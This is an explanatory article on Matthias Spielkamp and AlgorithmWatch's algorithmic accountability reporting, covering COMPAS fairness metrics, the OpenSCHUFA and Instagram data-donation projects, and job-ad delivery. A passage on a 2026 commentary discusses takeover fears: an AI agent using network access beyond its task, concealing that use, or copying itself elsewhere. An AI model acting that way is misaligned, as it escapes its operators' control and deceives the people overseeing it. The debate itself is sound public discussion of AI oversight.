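# Matthias Spielkamp and algorithmic accountability journalism at AlgorithmWatch

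## Spielkamp's case for journalism as a check on automated decisions

Matthias Spielkamp is a German journalist and a co-founder and the executive director of AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit organisation in Berlin and Zurich that investigates how automated systems affect people and campaigns for rules to govern them. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Shareholders* page, he has master's degrees in journalism from the University of Colorado and in philosophy from the Free University of Berlin. He sits on the boards of Stiftung Warentest, Germany's consumer-testing foundation, and the German section of Reporters Without Borders, which defends press freedom. According to his RightsCon conference profile, *Matthias Spielkamp*, he also helped to found iRights.info, an online magazine about law in the digital world, and headed its newsroom for a long time before becoming its publisher. He came to automated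 decisions by asking what journalists could do to hold such systems to account.

### From a question to an organisation

An automated decision-making (ADM) system consists of software that makes or prepares decisions about people, along with the rules and people around that software. In *The ADM Manifesto*, AlgorithmWatch's founders divided the process into stages. People design a way to gather data, gather it, write algorithms to analyse it and interpret the results using a model they have defined. The system then acts on that interpretation using a second model that people have defined. A lender, for instance, decides to record late phone bills, collects the records, turns them into a score, decides which scores count as risky and has the software refuse the risky applicants. Because very little of this is arithmetic, Spielkamp insisted that ADM is a system and not a technology in an April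 2018 interview with Sterniczky in *Promise and Prejudice*. He admitted that the definition has no clear boundary, since a machine that sorts peas by size also does what only humans once did, but nobody needs to monitor it.

The term "algorithmic accountability reporting" comes from Nicholas Diakopoulos, a specialist in computational journalism. In *The Algorithms Beat*, he describes it as the press's old watchdog role applied to the power that people wield through algorithms. Accountability here means that whoever builds or uses a system must explain and justify its decisions to others who can impose consequences. Reporters contribute by raising public pressure. Their stories tend to start from discrimination, errors, breaches of law or social norms, or people misusing a tool. Their methods include interviews with insiders, requests for public records and audits, in which a reporter varies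 a system's inputs, records the outputs and infers from the pattern how the system behaves.

Spielkamp (2017), in *AlgorithmWatch*, traces the organisation to a debate among a small international group of journalists in early 2015, set off by Diakopoulos's report on the subject. His own interest seems to be older, since he told Odenthal (2018), in *Can an algorithm help us to make decisions?*, that he had already spent four years trying to raise money for workshops on the role of journalists in algorithmic accountability. Every donor he asked was sceptical and did not understand what he meant. If the four years are right, he began before 2013, when Diakopoulos coined the phrase "algorithmic accountability". An application to the Volkswagen Foundation, made with the data journalist Lorenz Matzat and the computer scientist Katharina Zweig, also failed. Matzat then wrote to say that he had reserved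 the name AlgorithmWatch on Twitter and as a web domain. The group decided to publish a manifesto and a mission statement first and hope that money would follow, which it did about a year later.

Accounts of AlgorithmWatch's founding disagree because they date it from different events. Odenthal dates it to the end of 2015, when Spielkamp, Matzat, Zweig and the legal philosopher Lorena Jaume-Palasí came together. The public launch was in May 2016 at re:publica, a Berlin conference on digital society, where Zweig presented the manifesto in *Democracy in the Age of Algorithms* (2016). Her slides traced a "long chain of responsibility" from the researchers who develop a method, through the programmers and data scientists who apply it, to the institutions that act on its results. At the end of the chain she listed candidates for holding it to account, starting with journalism, each with a question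 mark. AlgorithmWatch's *Transparency & Governance reporting* dates the legal entity, a charitable limited company, to 2017, and the organisation's press releases use that year.

### The argument

Spielkamp has made his case piecemeal, in essays, interviews and talks. It starts with how much automated decisions can affect people's lives. He told Odenthal that a credit score can determine whether someone gets a home loan, a mobile phone contract or an internet connection. *Ethics and algorithmic processes for decision making and decision support* (Jaume-Palasí and Spielkamp, 2017) gave a wider range of examples, from cars that brake by themselves to decisions about releasing people from prison. Often a person signs off on the result, but Spielkamp doubts that this changes much. He asked Sterniczky to imagine a lender that grants mortgages above a score of 97 per cent. An employee who sees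 96.8 on the screen will most likely refuse, because approval would need a special justification.

People subject to automated decisions cannot see how those decisions were made. In their manifesto, AlgorithmWatch's founders called this "not a law of nature". German law entitles people to the data behind their credit score, but Spielkamp complained that this data can baffle even an expert, and people cannot dispute a record they cannot understand. Even a clear record would show applicants only their own cases. If a lender's software turns down women more often than equally reliable men, the pattern appears only across thousands of cases, which somebody has to collect.

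Spielkamp wants societies, "and not only algorithm makers", to make the value judgements that go into automated systems, because the number of innocent people a system may inconvenience for each culprit it catches is not a technical matter. He also distrusts what companies say about their own products. In the European AI Fund's *Interview with Matthias Spielkamp, AlgorithmWatch*, he accused them of a "strategy to perplex", in which they present their technology as too complex for outsiders to understand and therefore to regulate. He answered that outsiders don't need to understand it. If they find that software for detecting skin cancer does worse on people of colour, they have done their part, and the developer is responsible for building a system that does not discriminate. This leaves reporters with much less to prove. Diakopoulos also advises them to document outcomes before trying to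 explain mechanisms.

Even so, few newsrooms investigate automated decisions. For AlgorithmWatch's *Algorithmic Accountability Reporting*, Sonja Peteranderl, a journalist and former AlgorithmWatch fellow, asked practitioners why. Christina Elmer, a professor of digital journalism who used to run data journalism at Der Spiegel, said that such projects need an almost scientific design, often attract disappointing readership, and fall to the same few data journalists who had to cover the pandemic and the energy transition. Uli Köppen of the public broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk said that her team drops a subject if it can't arrive at a decent hypothesis within four weeks. Elmer is a shareholder of AlgorithmWatch, so she has an interest in the subject. Her account of Der Spiegel's practice is stronger evidence than her opinion. In *Algorithms in the Spotlight*, she writes that all of the newsroom's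 projects in this field up to then had come about through cooperation with organisations or freelancers.

The media scholar Axel Bruns took notes on Spielkamp's September 2025 keynote in Hamburg and published them as *A Brief History of AlgorithmWatch and Its Fight for Algorithmic Accountability* (Bruns, 2025). In Bruns's paraphrase, Spielkamp concluded that algorithmic accountability calls for investigations closer to journalism than to academic research in speed and style, but that journalism's finances have become too precarious to support them. This left room for an organisation with philanthropic funding and the tools of investigative data journalism.

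This last step is the least well supported. Newsrooms' lack of money is an argument for donor funding, but it does not show that the organization receiving the money should also campaign for legislation. In the United States, donors already fund ProPublica and The Markup, non-profit publications that investigate algorithms.

Spielkamp acknowledges limits to what exposure can achieve. He told Odenthal that transparency can only be the basis, never the goal. A sixty-page privacy statement is transparent in a sense but leaves the reader helpless, and a user who understands exactly what Facebook does with personal data still has no equivalent service to move to. He told Sterniczky that access to source code is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for understanding a system's consequences, which also depend on its purpose, models and data. He also does not expect publicity to replace regulation.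 He told the European AI Fund that democratic societies need clear laws on what is acceptable, and ways of enforcing them when companies or authorities break the rules. Elmer made the same point from the newsroom's perspective when she told Peteranderl that, without regulation, reporters set off scandals that quickly fade.

Loi and Spielkamp make the case more formally in *Towards accountability in the use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations*, a study of 16 sets of guidelines on AI in public administration. They argue that officials who hand tasks to computers often delegate them imperfectly, for instance because responsibility is spread over many people or because people accept a system out of ignorance. They see two remedies, openness to the public and openness to auditors who act for the public. They also found the guidelines unclear about what entitles auditors to inspect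 a system and what their audits should achieve. Formal access is not enough, however. Data protection officials may inspect all of the scoring at Schufa, Germany's leading credit bureau, but Spielkamp said they lacked the expertise to do it properly.

Spielkamp sees both benefits and dangers in automated decision systems, and has never argued for abolishing them. BOKU's *AlgorithmWatch* (2017) summarises a January 2017 lecture in which he listed speed, efficiency and possibly fairer decisions among the benefits, and border control and crime forecasting among the dangerous uses. This view shaped how he read the most famous investigation in the field.

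### Two measures of fairness

COMPAS is a program that estimates, from a questionnaire about criminal history and attitudes, how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. American judges consult it on bail and sentencing. In 2016 ProPublica obtained the scores of more than 10,000 people arrested in one Florida county and checked who reoffended. The program was about equally accurate for Black and white defendants, but Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to be labeled high-risk. White defendants were more likely to be labeled low-risk and then reoffend. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that the reporters had misread the data, and three criminal-justice researchers also disputed the analysis.

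Spielkamp examined the dispute between ProPublica and Northpointe in *Inspecting Algorithms for Bias*, an essay published in MIT Technology Review in June 2017. He asked Krishna Gummadi, who studies algorithmic fairness at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems, which side was right, and Gummadi answered that both were. ProPublica had compared false positive rates (the share of non-reoffenders whom the system flags) and false negative rates (the share of reoffenders whom it misses). Northpointe had compared positive predictive values (the share of flagged people who reoffend) and had found them similar for both races.

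An invented example with two groups of 1,000 people shows how both can be right. In group A, 500 people will reoffend, and in group B, 200 will. The system flags exactly as many people in each group as will reoffend, but not always the right people.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| People who do not | 500 | 800 |
| People the system flags | 500 | 200 |
| Correct flags | 350 | 140 |
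| False flags | 150 | 60 |
| Positive predictive value | 350 / 500 = 70% | 140 / 200 = 70% |
| False positive rate | 150 / 500 = 30% | 60 / 800 = 7.5% |

A flag means the same thing in both groups: seven times out of ten the person reoffends. Yet a harmless person in group A runs four times the risk of a flag. The cause lies in how the quantities hang together. If *p* is the share of a group that reoffends, *c* the share of those reoffenders whom the system catches and *V* the positive predictive value, then

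false positive rate = *c* × (1 − *V*) / *V* × *p* / (1 − *p*).

Here *c* and *V* are both 70% in each group, so the first two factors multiply to 0.3 in both. The last factor is 1 for group A and 0.25 for group B, which accounts for the whole gap. Spielkamp wrote that such a divergence is "mathematically likely" when reoffending rates differ. That understates it, because no adjustment can make all three measures equal across groups with different rates unless the system catches nobody or never raises a false alarm. To bring group A's false positive rate down to 7.5% at the same predictive value, the system would have to flag about 125 people instead of 500, and it would catch about 88 reoffenders instead of 350.

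A reporter could accurately report any of several findings from this table. The system wrongly flags harmless people in group A at four times the rate in group B. It wrongly flags 150 people in group A and 60 in group B, or two and a half times as many. Its flags are equally likely to be correct in both groups. Its overall accuracy is about 70% for group A and 88% for group B. A defendant who will stay out of trouble and wants to know the risk of being flagged needs the false positive rate, while a judge considering someone already flagged needs the predictive value.

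Spielkamp concluded that lawmakers, courts and an informed public should decide which measure comes first. A reporter who prints only one figure therefore makes that decision for them. A story about harm to innocent people can reasonably lead with the false positive rate, but it should give the other measure and both groups' reoffending rates close by, and specify which measure the word "biased" refers to. Diakopoulos leans further towards ProPublica and faults Northpointe's definition for ignoring that mistakes fell disproportionately on Black people. He also notes that ProPublica's analysis counted rearrests. If police stop one group more often, its recorded reoffending rate may be inflated, and equal predictive values would then be weaker evidence of fairness than they seem.

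Spielkamp wrote in the essay that he feared people might demonise the technology undeservedly. He pointed out that human judgement has a poor record too, citing New York's stop-and-frisk programme, in which 88% of the 4.4 million police stops led to no further action and about 83% of the people stopped were Black or Hispanic. This balance proved harder to keep outside the essay. A year later, he told Odenthal without qualification that ProPublica had found COMPAS to discriminate against Black people.

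### Can campaigners report?

AlgorithmWatch wants particular laws, which gives it a motive to find the abuses those laws would prevent. Its entry in the German parliament's lobby register, Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026), covers five legislative projects, including a national ban on remote biometric identification in public spaces and a public register of the state's AI systems. Seven people, including Spielkamp, lobby for the organisation, though their lobbying in 2025 added up to only about half a full-time post. Spielkamp sometimes uses campaign language. In AlgorithmWatch's *2024 AW Annual Report* (2026), he asked readers to join a battle against "many Goliaths" and to keep up the pressure on companies.

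AlgorithmWatch's funding raises a related worry. Martina Schmidt-Wirtschaftsprüfung GmbH's audit report, *Bericht über die freiwillige Prüfung des Jahresabschlusses zum 31.12.2025* (2026), puts income for 2025 at about 2.0 million euros, 95.9% of it from grants and subsidies. One federal ministry supplied roughly a fifth of the total, which is awkward for an organization that investigates public authorities. A funder can influence the organization's work without changing any findings, by paying for research on some subjects and not others.

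Spielkamp accepts the word "advocacy". He told Odenthal that the group does not merely want to have an ideology but wants "to deliver on facts", some of which it has to gather itself. This is a sound defence of individual findings, provided that outsiders can check the data and the method. It does not answer the harder part of the objection, because partiality works more through selection than through falsehood, as the four true headlines about one invented table show. Judging the group's partiality therefore requires knowing which systems it examines and what it does with results that do not help its cause.

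The evidence on AlgorithmWatch's neutrality is mixed. Its 2017 study of Google searches, which used data from volunteers, found that results differed very little from person to person, and the group published this even though it gave campaigners little to complain about. But Bruns reports that by September 2025 AlgorithmWatch had joined media-industry and journalists' associations in a legal complaint against Google over the AI summaries above search results. That complaint is relevant to anyone reading its next investigation of Google. Ordinary newsrooms are not a neutral standard of comparison either. Peteranderl cites a 2018 Reuters Institute analysis of more than 700 British reports on AI, which found that around 60% were about the industry's products, initiatives or announcements. AlgorithmWatch at least declares its position, so readers can take it into account.

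### The 2026 commentary

Spielkamp also criticizes the press for depending on the industry's own account in his most recent statement on the subject, a guest commentary of 14 September 2026 for netzpolitik.org, a German news site on digital rights. *Künstliche Intelligenz ist kein Naturereignis* ("Artificial intelligence is not a natural event") (Spielkamp, 2026) responds to an essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Amodei had called for slower development and warned that a swarm of AI systems might otherwise take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed. In Spielkamp's view, journalists then amplified the alarm with talk of the end of the modern world. He takes the warnings as a boast that the companies have made products so powerful that they struggle to control them.

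Spielkamp takes the danger seriously. He quotes the technology critic Brian Merchant, who considers such warnings hype, marketing and a sign of real peril all at once. He grants that current generative AI can act more autonomously than a calculator and that this increases the risk of harm. But he rejects the story of a machine that breaks out by itself. Here he relies on Virginia Dignum, professor of responsible AI at Umeå University in Sweden, who argues that hacking, acquiring resources and self-improvement all require computing power, energy, money and access rights, all of which people grant. On this view, an actor with wide powers and no oversight is a failure of management. Spielkamp asks why nobody at OpenAI faces the threat of prison over the company's intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI firm. He adds that when faulty intelligence brought the world close to nuclear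 war, people tried to build better controls rather than blaming the warheads. The idea goes back to the founders' 2016 manifesto, which held the creators of ADM responsible for its results.

People who don't run AI companies also fear a loss of control. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared a Turing Award for research that underlies today's systems, have warned of it publicly since 2023. Researchers who share this fear can accept Dignum's premise and still worry, because people who grant a system power may not be able to control how it is used. An operator may give a capable agent access to a network for one task, and the agent may use that access for another, conceal that use, or copy itself elsewhere before anyone steps in. Spielkamp quotes Amodei's particular concern that systems that help to improve themselves could advance beyond people's ability to understand them. Companies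 are still responsible in such cases, but there is disagreement over whether the people responsible could stop a system once it had gone wrong. A reporter can ask what access the company granted, who was able to revoke it, and how long that took the last time.

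## Investigations with newsrooms using data donated by the public

Companies rarely tell outsiders how their systems reached a result, so for its first investigations AlgorithmWatch turned to ordinary users. In data donation, volunteers help outsiders study a service by handing over their own records or installing software that records what the service shows them. The organisers start from something users can see or have a legal right to obtain, such as a page of search results or a credit report. They build a tool to collect it, and a newsroom with a large readership appeals for volunteers. The copies go, without names, to a central database. Analysts discard faulty entries, then compare the copies with one another or with what an even-handed service would have shown. The method doesn't require the company's permission or its source code, but the organisers have to work with whoever volunteers.

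### Google searches before the 2017 election

In 2011 the American activist Eli Pariser argued that personalised services enclose people in a "filter bubble" of material that matches their views. His evidence included two friends who got very different Google results for the same word. AlgorithmWatch wanted to know whether Google did this to German voters before the September 2017 federal election. It approached Der Spiegel because it needed a partner with a large readership, according to Elmer's *Algorithms in the Spotlight*. Six state media authorities commissioned the study, and the Kaiserslautern research group of AlgorithmWatch's co-founder Katharina Zweig did the analysis, according to the science news service idw.

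Krafft, Gamer and Zweig (2018), in *What did you see?*, describe how volunteers installed a browser plug-in that searched Google and Google News for the names of seven parties and nine leading politicians. The plug-in ran the searches every four hours if the browser was open and sent the first page of results to the researchers. The analysis covered 27 days up to the election.

Published counts of participants range from about 1,500 to 4,400 because they refer to different stages. There were 4,384 installations, which Elmer rounds to 4,400 participants. The first Firefox version gave all its users the same identification number, so the researchers discarded its data, which included a third of the links from ordinary searches. After they also removed faulty and foreign-language lists, 1,705 users remained for Google Search and 1,550 for Google News. The cleaned data contained about 3.6 million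 search results and 5.6 million news results. Elmer's total of almost six million may refer to the news results alone.

To measure personalisation, the researchers compared users' lists of results in pairs for each name and time, and subtracted the average number of shared links from the average length of a list. The difference is an upper limit on personalisation, because lists can also vary with where people live. After the first month, *Filterblase geplatzt?*, by Krafft, Gamer and colleagues, reported that seven or eight of about nine ordinary results for a politician were the same for everyone, so at most one or two could be personal. Lists for parties differed by up to about four links, with the largest differences for the CSU, which stands only in Bavaria. The differences shrank when the researchers compared people in the same area, which suggests that Google was adapting results to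 places more than to individuals.

The search terms make this a narrow finding. A search for a party's name has obvious results, and for six of the seven parties the most frequent site was the party's own. Google has far more choice in what to show someone who asks a question about rents or asylum. According to Bruns, Spielkamp conceded in his 2025 keynote that such generic terms may not reflect how people really search.

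The panel is a harder problem because the volunteers had selected themselves, and many were presumably Spiegel readers. Krafft and colleagues assumed that a representative group would have produced much the same result. But if the volunteers had similar political tastes, their search results would look alike even if Google tailored them to those tastes. A proper test needs committed supporters of opposing parties, and the plug-in recorded users' location, language and login status but nothing about their politics. Its automatic searches also visibly raised the popularity of two less famous politicians on Google Trends, Google's public index of search interest. The researchers thought that this hardly affected the results, because nobody clicked on the links, but they could not prove it.

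The study is good evidence that Google barely personalised these users' searches for these 16 names in 2017. It has no bearing on social media feeds, which prompt much of the worry about filter bubbles. Elmer called the findings "rather unspectacular" and valued the project mainly for teaching readers how such systems work. Spielkamp would have liked to follow it with a permanent, representative panel.

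### OpenSCHUFA

In early 2018 AlgorithmWatch and the Open Knowledge Foundation Germany, which campaigns for open data, set out to reconstruct the formula behind Schufa's credit scores. The Federal Court of Justice had ruled in 2014 that Schufa could keep the formula secret, but people could order a free copy of their own report. Spielkamp told Odenthal that more than 1,800 supporters contributed nearly 44,000 euros for the software. Volunteers ordered their report, waited weeks for it to arrive by post, photographed it and uploaded the picture. On its *OpenSCHUFA* page, AlgorithmWatch also invited them to give their age, gender, income, postcode and number of recent moves. Data journalists at Der Spiegel and Bayerischer Rundfunk used text-recognition software to convert the photographs into a table. Elmer writes that they analysed the data separately from the two campaign groups to stay independent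 of the crowdfunding.

About nine in ten volunteers never uploaded anything. In October 2018 Spielkamp counted over 27,000 requests for reports and about 2,900 uploads. A month later the Open Knowledge Foundation (2018) reported more than 30,000 requests and more than 3,000 uploads. AlgorithmWatch's *SCHUFA, a black box* gives the number of reports the journalists analysed as "roughly 2000", while Elmer's chapter gives about 2,800. The lower figure may leave out incomplete reports. The introduction to *SPIEGEL ONLINE*, an interview with Elmer, Pauly and Stotz, mentions 16,000 credit reports, which matches none of the other counts.

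Patrick Stotz of Der Spiegel explained part of the loss to Diakopoulos for CJR's *What a report from Germany teaches us about investigating algorithms* (2019). To protect anonymity, the organisers had not collected email addresses, so they could not remind people to upload their reports when they arrived weeks later. In May 2018 the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect, and Schufa began sending people less information, no longer listing their scores under several versions of the formula. The organisers had planned to appeal to groups missing from the sample, but they could not use the new reports.

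Nobody knows exactly how the sample was skewed. Spielkamp, who had seen the donors' data, described them as mostly well-off people from the organisers' own "bubble", without bad scores. The banking magazine bank und markt guessed the opposite in *Neue Diskussion um die Schufa-Scores* (2018), that people with mediocre scores would be most likely to suspect the system. With either skew, the sample can't be used to estimate how many Germans have a bad score, and it can also show false differences between groups. Suppose one man in ten has a poor score at every age, but young men with poor scores are three times as likely to donate their data as other men. A quarter of the young men in the sample would then have a poor score, against a tenth of the older men, although Schufa treated both alike.

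Schufa objected that the sample amounted to 0.0042% of the 67.5 million people on its files. This is the weaker criticism, because a random sample of 2,800 would estimate any percentage in the population to within about two percentage points, however large the population. Sample size matters more for reconstructing a formula with many variables, which the project never managed to do.

The journalists' best finding was that Schufa had issued four versions of its score since 1997 and was still supplying old ones, so the same person could look more or less creditworthy depending on which version a bank had bought. In one case versions 2 and 3 differed by up to 10 per cent. This finding does not depend on who volunteered, because each donor serves as their own comparison and a single report is enough to prove that the problem exists. Köppen (2020), in *Why Algorithmic Accountability Reporting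 Is So Important*, adds that Schufa itself described the newer versions as more accurate. The company had planned to retire version 1 in June 2018 and version 2 in June 2019.

Some people in the sample had poor ratings although Schufa held nothing negative about them, and for almost a quarter of the sample it held at most three pieces of business information. The journalists also found better scores among older people, women and those who moved house less often, which is suggestive, but the selection problem applies in full to this result. The Open Knowledge Foundation admitted that the data could not show how age, sex or moves entered the calculation.

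It nevertheless declared the scoring procedure "broken", and Elmer wrote that the results showed discrimination. Both claims went too far, because a score is a forecast, and a person who has never missed a payment can still be a poor risk. Bank und markt pointed out that young men run into excessive debt more often than other groups, so a lower average score for them need not be an error. To find out whether the score is unfair to young men who pay their bills, a reporter needs to know who later paid. ProPublica had reoffending records for COMPAS, but OpenSCHUFA had no repayment records, so it could not calculate a false positive rate for anyone.

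Schufa had attacked the campaign from the start, saying in a February 2018 statement quoted by bank und markt (2018) that publishing the formula would encourage abuse and fraud. According to AlgorithmWatch, it later answered the journalists' questions at length but forbade them to quote or even summarise the answers. The consumer protection minister responded to the stories by calling for people to be told which factors shape their score and how much each one counts. Elmer later reported no fundamental change in how politicians dealt with such systems.

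The Open Knowledge Foundation also claimed that OpenSCHUFA had prompted the government's advisory council for consumer affairs (SVRV) to write a report on scoring. The report's acknowledgements list people from both campaign groups, but also Schufa. The council as a whole asked only for disclosure of the factors that matter most to consumers, and the demand to disclose every factor came from a minority opinion.

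Consumers have since gained rights in other ways. On 7 December 2023 the EU Court of Justice ruled that a credit score is itself an automated decision if it largely determines whether someone gets a contract. The person can then demand human review, state their case and contest the outcome. Aussiedlerbote reported that Schufa welcomed the clarity and said most of its customers did not treat the score as the sole deciding factor. In March 2026 Schufa introduced a new score, from 100 to 999, that consumers can see free of charge. PwC Legal quotes the company as calling it "the world's first fully transparent score". Schufa has published the score's twelve criteria and their relative influence.

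vzbv's *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by the federation of German consumer organisations, analyses complaints from the first three months. One man with over 300,000 euros in ready money and no debts received 695 points and felt harmed by the score. Others objected that moving house or switching to a cheaper bank cost them points. These are striking cases picked out by advice centres, and vzbv warns that they cannot show how common such problems are. They do suggest that length of residence, which the journalists could only infer in 2018, openly counts in the new formula. A further law on scoring, section 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act, was due to apply from November 2026. vzbv attributes the stronger rights to the court and the legislature and does not mention OpenSCHUFA.

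### Instagram and bare skin

For its next donation project, AlgorithmWatch returned to browser software to study which posts Instagram puts at the top of a user's feed. Nicolas Kayser-Bril, a reporter at AlgorithmWatch, published the results in *Undress or fail* in 2020 with the European Data Journalism Network. He had heard from a food entrepreneur with 53,000 followers that her pictures reached few of them unless she posed in swimwear. He and his colleagues picked 37 people from 12 countries who used Instagram for business, 14 of them men, and asked 26 volunteers to follow some of them. An add-on opened each volunteer's feed at regular intervals and noted which posts came first.

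From February to May, the entrepreneurs published 1,737 posts. Image-recognition software detected women in bikinis or underwear, or bare-chested men, in 21% of them, but such posts made up 30% of what the volunteers saw from the same accounts. Kayser-Bril estimated that posts with undressed women were 54% more likely to appear in the volunteers' feeds, and those with undressed men 28% more likely. Pictures of food or landscapes were about 60% less likely to appear.

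The statistical report behind the story, *Undress or fail* by the data journalist Schacht (2020), uses a slightly larger set of accounts and posts and arrives at 56% and 35%. It divides a category's share of the posts shown by its share of the posts published, a ratio that should be about 1 if there is no favouritism.

| Posts containing | Share of posts published | Share of posts shown | Ratio |
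|---|---|---|---|
| Women in underwear or bikinis | 244 / 1,831 = 13.3% | 609 / 2,924 = 20.8% | 1.56 |
| Bare-chested men | 129 / 1,831 = 7.0% | 278 / 2,924 = 9.5% | 1.35 |
| Any image the software rated "racy" | 705 / 1,831 = 38.5% | 1,413 / 2,924 = 48.3% | 1.25 |

Schacht had expected an advantage only for women's pictures, so half of the starting hypothesis failed. The differences passed a standard significance test, but that test treats every sighting as independent. The sightings came from only 26 people, a few of whom supplied most of the data, and often included the same post more than once. The evidence is therefore weaker than the test result suggests. The pattern did not appear at all for about a third of the volunteers with enough data.

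Facebook, which owned Instagram, said that the research was flawed and showed "a misunderstanding of how Instagram works", but did not list the flaws. It said that it ranked posts by the content and accounts a user had shown interest in, not by "arbitrary factors like the presence of swimwear". The denial and the finding can both be true, because software that ranks by predicted interest will promote swimwear pictures if people linger on them, even without a rule about swimwear. Kayser-Bril cited a Facebook patent that names "state of undress" as a feature that could help predict engagement, but a patent shows only what a company has thought of doing. An entrepreneur who gets fewer customers when she is dressed in her pictures has the same problem either way. The study supports her suspicion without showing how the ranking works, and its headline, that the algorithm "strong-arms" users into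 showing skin, overstates what data from 26 volunteers can show.

### The 2021 shutdown

AlgorithmWatch kept the add-on running and recruited about 1,500 volunteers over 14 months. AlgorithmWatch and three Dutch newsrooms found that Instagram probably favoured pictures of faces over pictures containing text, which put politicians who posted written messages at a disadvantage. Facebook denied this too. The Munich daily Süddeutsche Zeitung joined as the German partner. Bruns's notes on the keynote describe the project with Süddeutsche Zeitung as a study of political posts on Facebook, but AlgorithmWatch's August 2021 statement shows that the platform was Instagram and that the project continued the one begun in March 2020.

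In early May 2021 Facebook asked for a meeting. It objected that its terms of service prohibit automated data collection, and that the add-on broke the GDPR because it collected pictures from people who had not agreed to take part. Facebook said it would move to "more formal engagement" if AlgorithmWatch did not resolve the matter. Bruns calls this a cease-and-desist request, while AlgorithmWatch described it as a thinly veiled threat. On 13 July AlgorithmWatch ended the project and deleted its data, though its media partners kept anonymised copies. AlgorithmWatch said an organisation its size could not risk a lawsuit against a company worth a trillion dollars.

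AlgorithmWatch answered the first objection by saying that volunteers were only looking at their own feeds and sharing what they saw. It answered the privacy objection by saying that its server deleted other people's data immediately on arrival, as anyone could check in the published source code. Immediate deletion deals with the danger of a leak or later misuse, but it does not fully settle the legal point, because receiving and deleting someone's picture is still processing under the GDPR and needs a legal basis. Public-interest research might provide one, but no court ever considered the question.

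There are reasons to doubt that privacy was Facebook's main concern. It had known about the project since at least May 2020 and had twice criticised the methods before it raised privacy. That same summer it shut down the accounts of New York University researchers who collected political advertisements with a similar tool, citing an order from the US Federal Trade Commission. The commission called that claim "inaccurate" and defended the researchers.

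### From collecting data to demanding it

AlgorithmWatch concluded that a platform could end any such study by rewriting its terms of service. It had already been pressing the EU to give researchers a legal right to data, and it then published an open letter that more than 6,000 people signed. Spielkamp, who is not a neutral source on AlgorithmWatch's influence, said in the keynote that EU leaders adopted many of the group's proposals and that the letter affected the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms.

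Article 40 of the DSA offers two routes to data from platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU. The more demanding route requires researchers to apply to a national regulator, usually the one in the country where the platform has its European base (Ireland for Instagram). They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and show that they need it to study a systemic risk, such as harm to elections or fundamental rights. If the regulator approves them, it orders the platform to supply the data. The platform can ask for changes on grounds of security or trade secrets, but must propose an alternative. Detailed rules for this route took effect only on 29 October 2025. The other route covers data that is already public, such as posts and view counts. It is also open to non-profit groups outside universities,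 and researchers deal directly with the platform.

Neither route suits a commercial newsroom, which would normally need an academic or non-profit partner. Applications also take time, and researchers must say in advance what they are looking for. AlgorithmWatch tried Article 40 as soon as it took effect and, according to Bruns, met considerable bureaucratic hurdles. Enforcement has begun, and in December 2025 the European Commission fined the platform X 120 million euros, partly because its terms of service barred eligible researchers from collecting public data themselves. Facebook had used a similar clause against the Instagram project.

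Researchers with legal access also depend on the company to supply complete and accurate data. AlgorithmWatch argued in its 2021 statement that nobody should rely on Facebook for this, noting that almost half of the British advertisements in the company's public archive had disappeared days before the 2019 general election. Donated data is one of the few ways to check the data a platform supplies. Spielkamp expects access under the DSA to remain limited even in the best conditions, and wants data donation to continue alongside it.

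## Reporting on job advertising and welfare systems

AlgorithmWatch's own reporters have also investigated systems without asking the public for data. For a 2020 story on job advertising, they bought ads on the platforms and measured the results. They could not test public employment services this way, so for two stories in 2019 they relied on official documents, statements and interviews with experts.

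### Six jobs in five countries

Nicolas Kayser-Bril and the freelance data journalist Moritz Zajonz wanted to know who sees a job advertisement when the advertiser expresses no preference. AlgorithmWatch's *Automated discrimination* describes how they bought ads on Facebook and Google for machine-learning developers, truck drivers, hairdressers, childcare workers, legal counsels and nurses. The ads ran in Germany, Poland, France, Spain and Switzerland and linked to real vacancies on the job portal Indeed. Each had a picture related to the job and used the masculine form of the job title. The reporters targeted the ads only by geographical area, which was mandatory. They then recorded how often each ad was shown to men and to women.

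In Germany, Facebook showed the truck-driver ad to 4,864 men and 386 women. It showed the childcare ad, which ran at the same time, to 258 men and 6,456 women. Women made up 7% of the first audience and 96% of the second.

The cause is ad delivery optimisation, in which the platform chooses who sees an ad within the audience the advertiser selected. Whenever someone opens Facebook, advertisers compete for the space in an automatic auction. The platform predicts how likely that person is to click on each ad and enters the ads with better chances into the auction. Suppose a click is worth one euro to a haulage firm, and the software predicts that 3% of men and 2% of women will click. Showing the ad is then worth three cents for a man and two for a woman. If a rival advertiser offers 2.5 cents for either, the haulage firm's ad is shown to every man and no women, even though the predicted click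 rates differ by only one percentage point.

The experiment is convincing because it compares two ads shown to the same pool of users. Facebook showed the truck ad to about 0.08 women per man and the childcare ad to 25, a ratio some 315 times higher. There may have been more men than women on Facebook that week, but that can't explain any of the difference because it would affect both ratios equally. Competition from other advertisers can't explain it alone either. If cosmetics firms bid heavily for women, both job ads should reach fewer women. That might exaggerate the truck ad's skew toward men, but it would reduce the childcare ad's skew toward women.

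But the reporters had chosen the pictures and the words. In a follow-up in France, they ran different ads for the same page of truck-driving jobs. One ad used the inclusive form *chauffeur·se* and another the feminine *chauffeuse*. A third replaced the picture of a truck with one of a country road, and a fourth with one of cosmetics. The split between men and women in the audience depended mostly on the picture. An employer who illustrates a vacancy with a truck may therefore be narrowing the ad's audience without knowing it.

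Piotr Sapiezynski, one of the Northeastern University researchers who had found the same kind of skew in the United States in 2019, told AlgorithmWatch that the split hardly changes over an ad's lifetime. Facebook's software must therefore choose an audience at the start, probably by predicting that users will react as they did to similar ads in the past, instead of learning from the first women who scroll past it.

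That prediction may be accurate, but the experiment could not test it because the reporters had no record of what users had clicked on before. The German figures also lack a baseline, which a complaint by the American group Real Women in Trucking does include, as described by its lawyers at Gupta Wessler. Women were 6% of the audience for a truck-driver ad but 54% of all users interested in job hunting, though that second figure covers people looking for any job, not just truck driving. Even if the prediction is accurate, a woman who wants to drive a truck never learns of the vacancy because of what other women click on.

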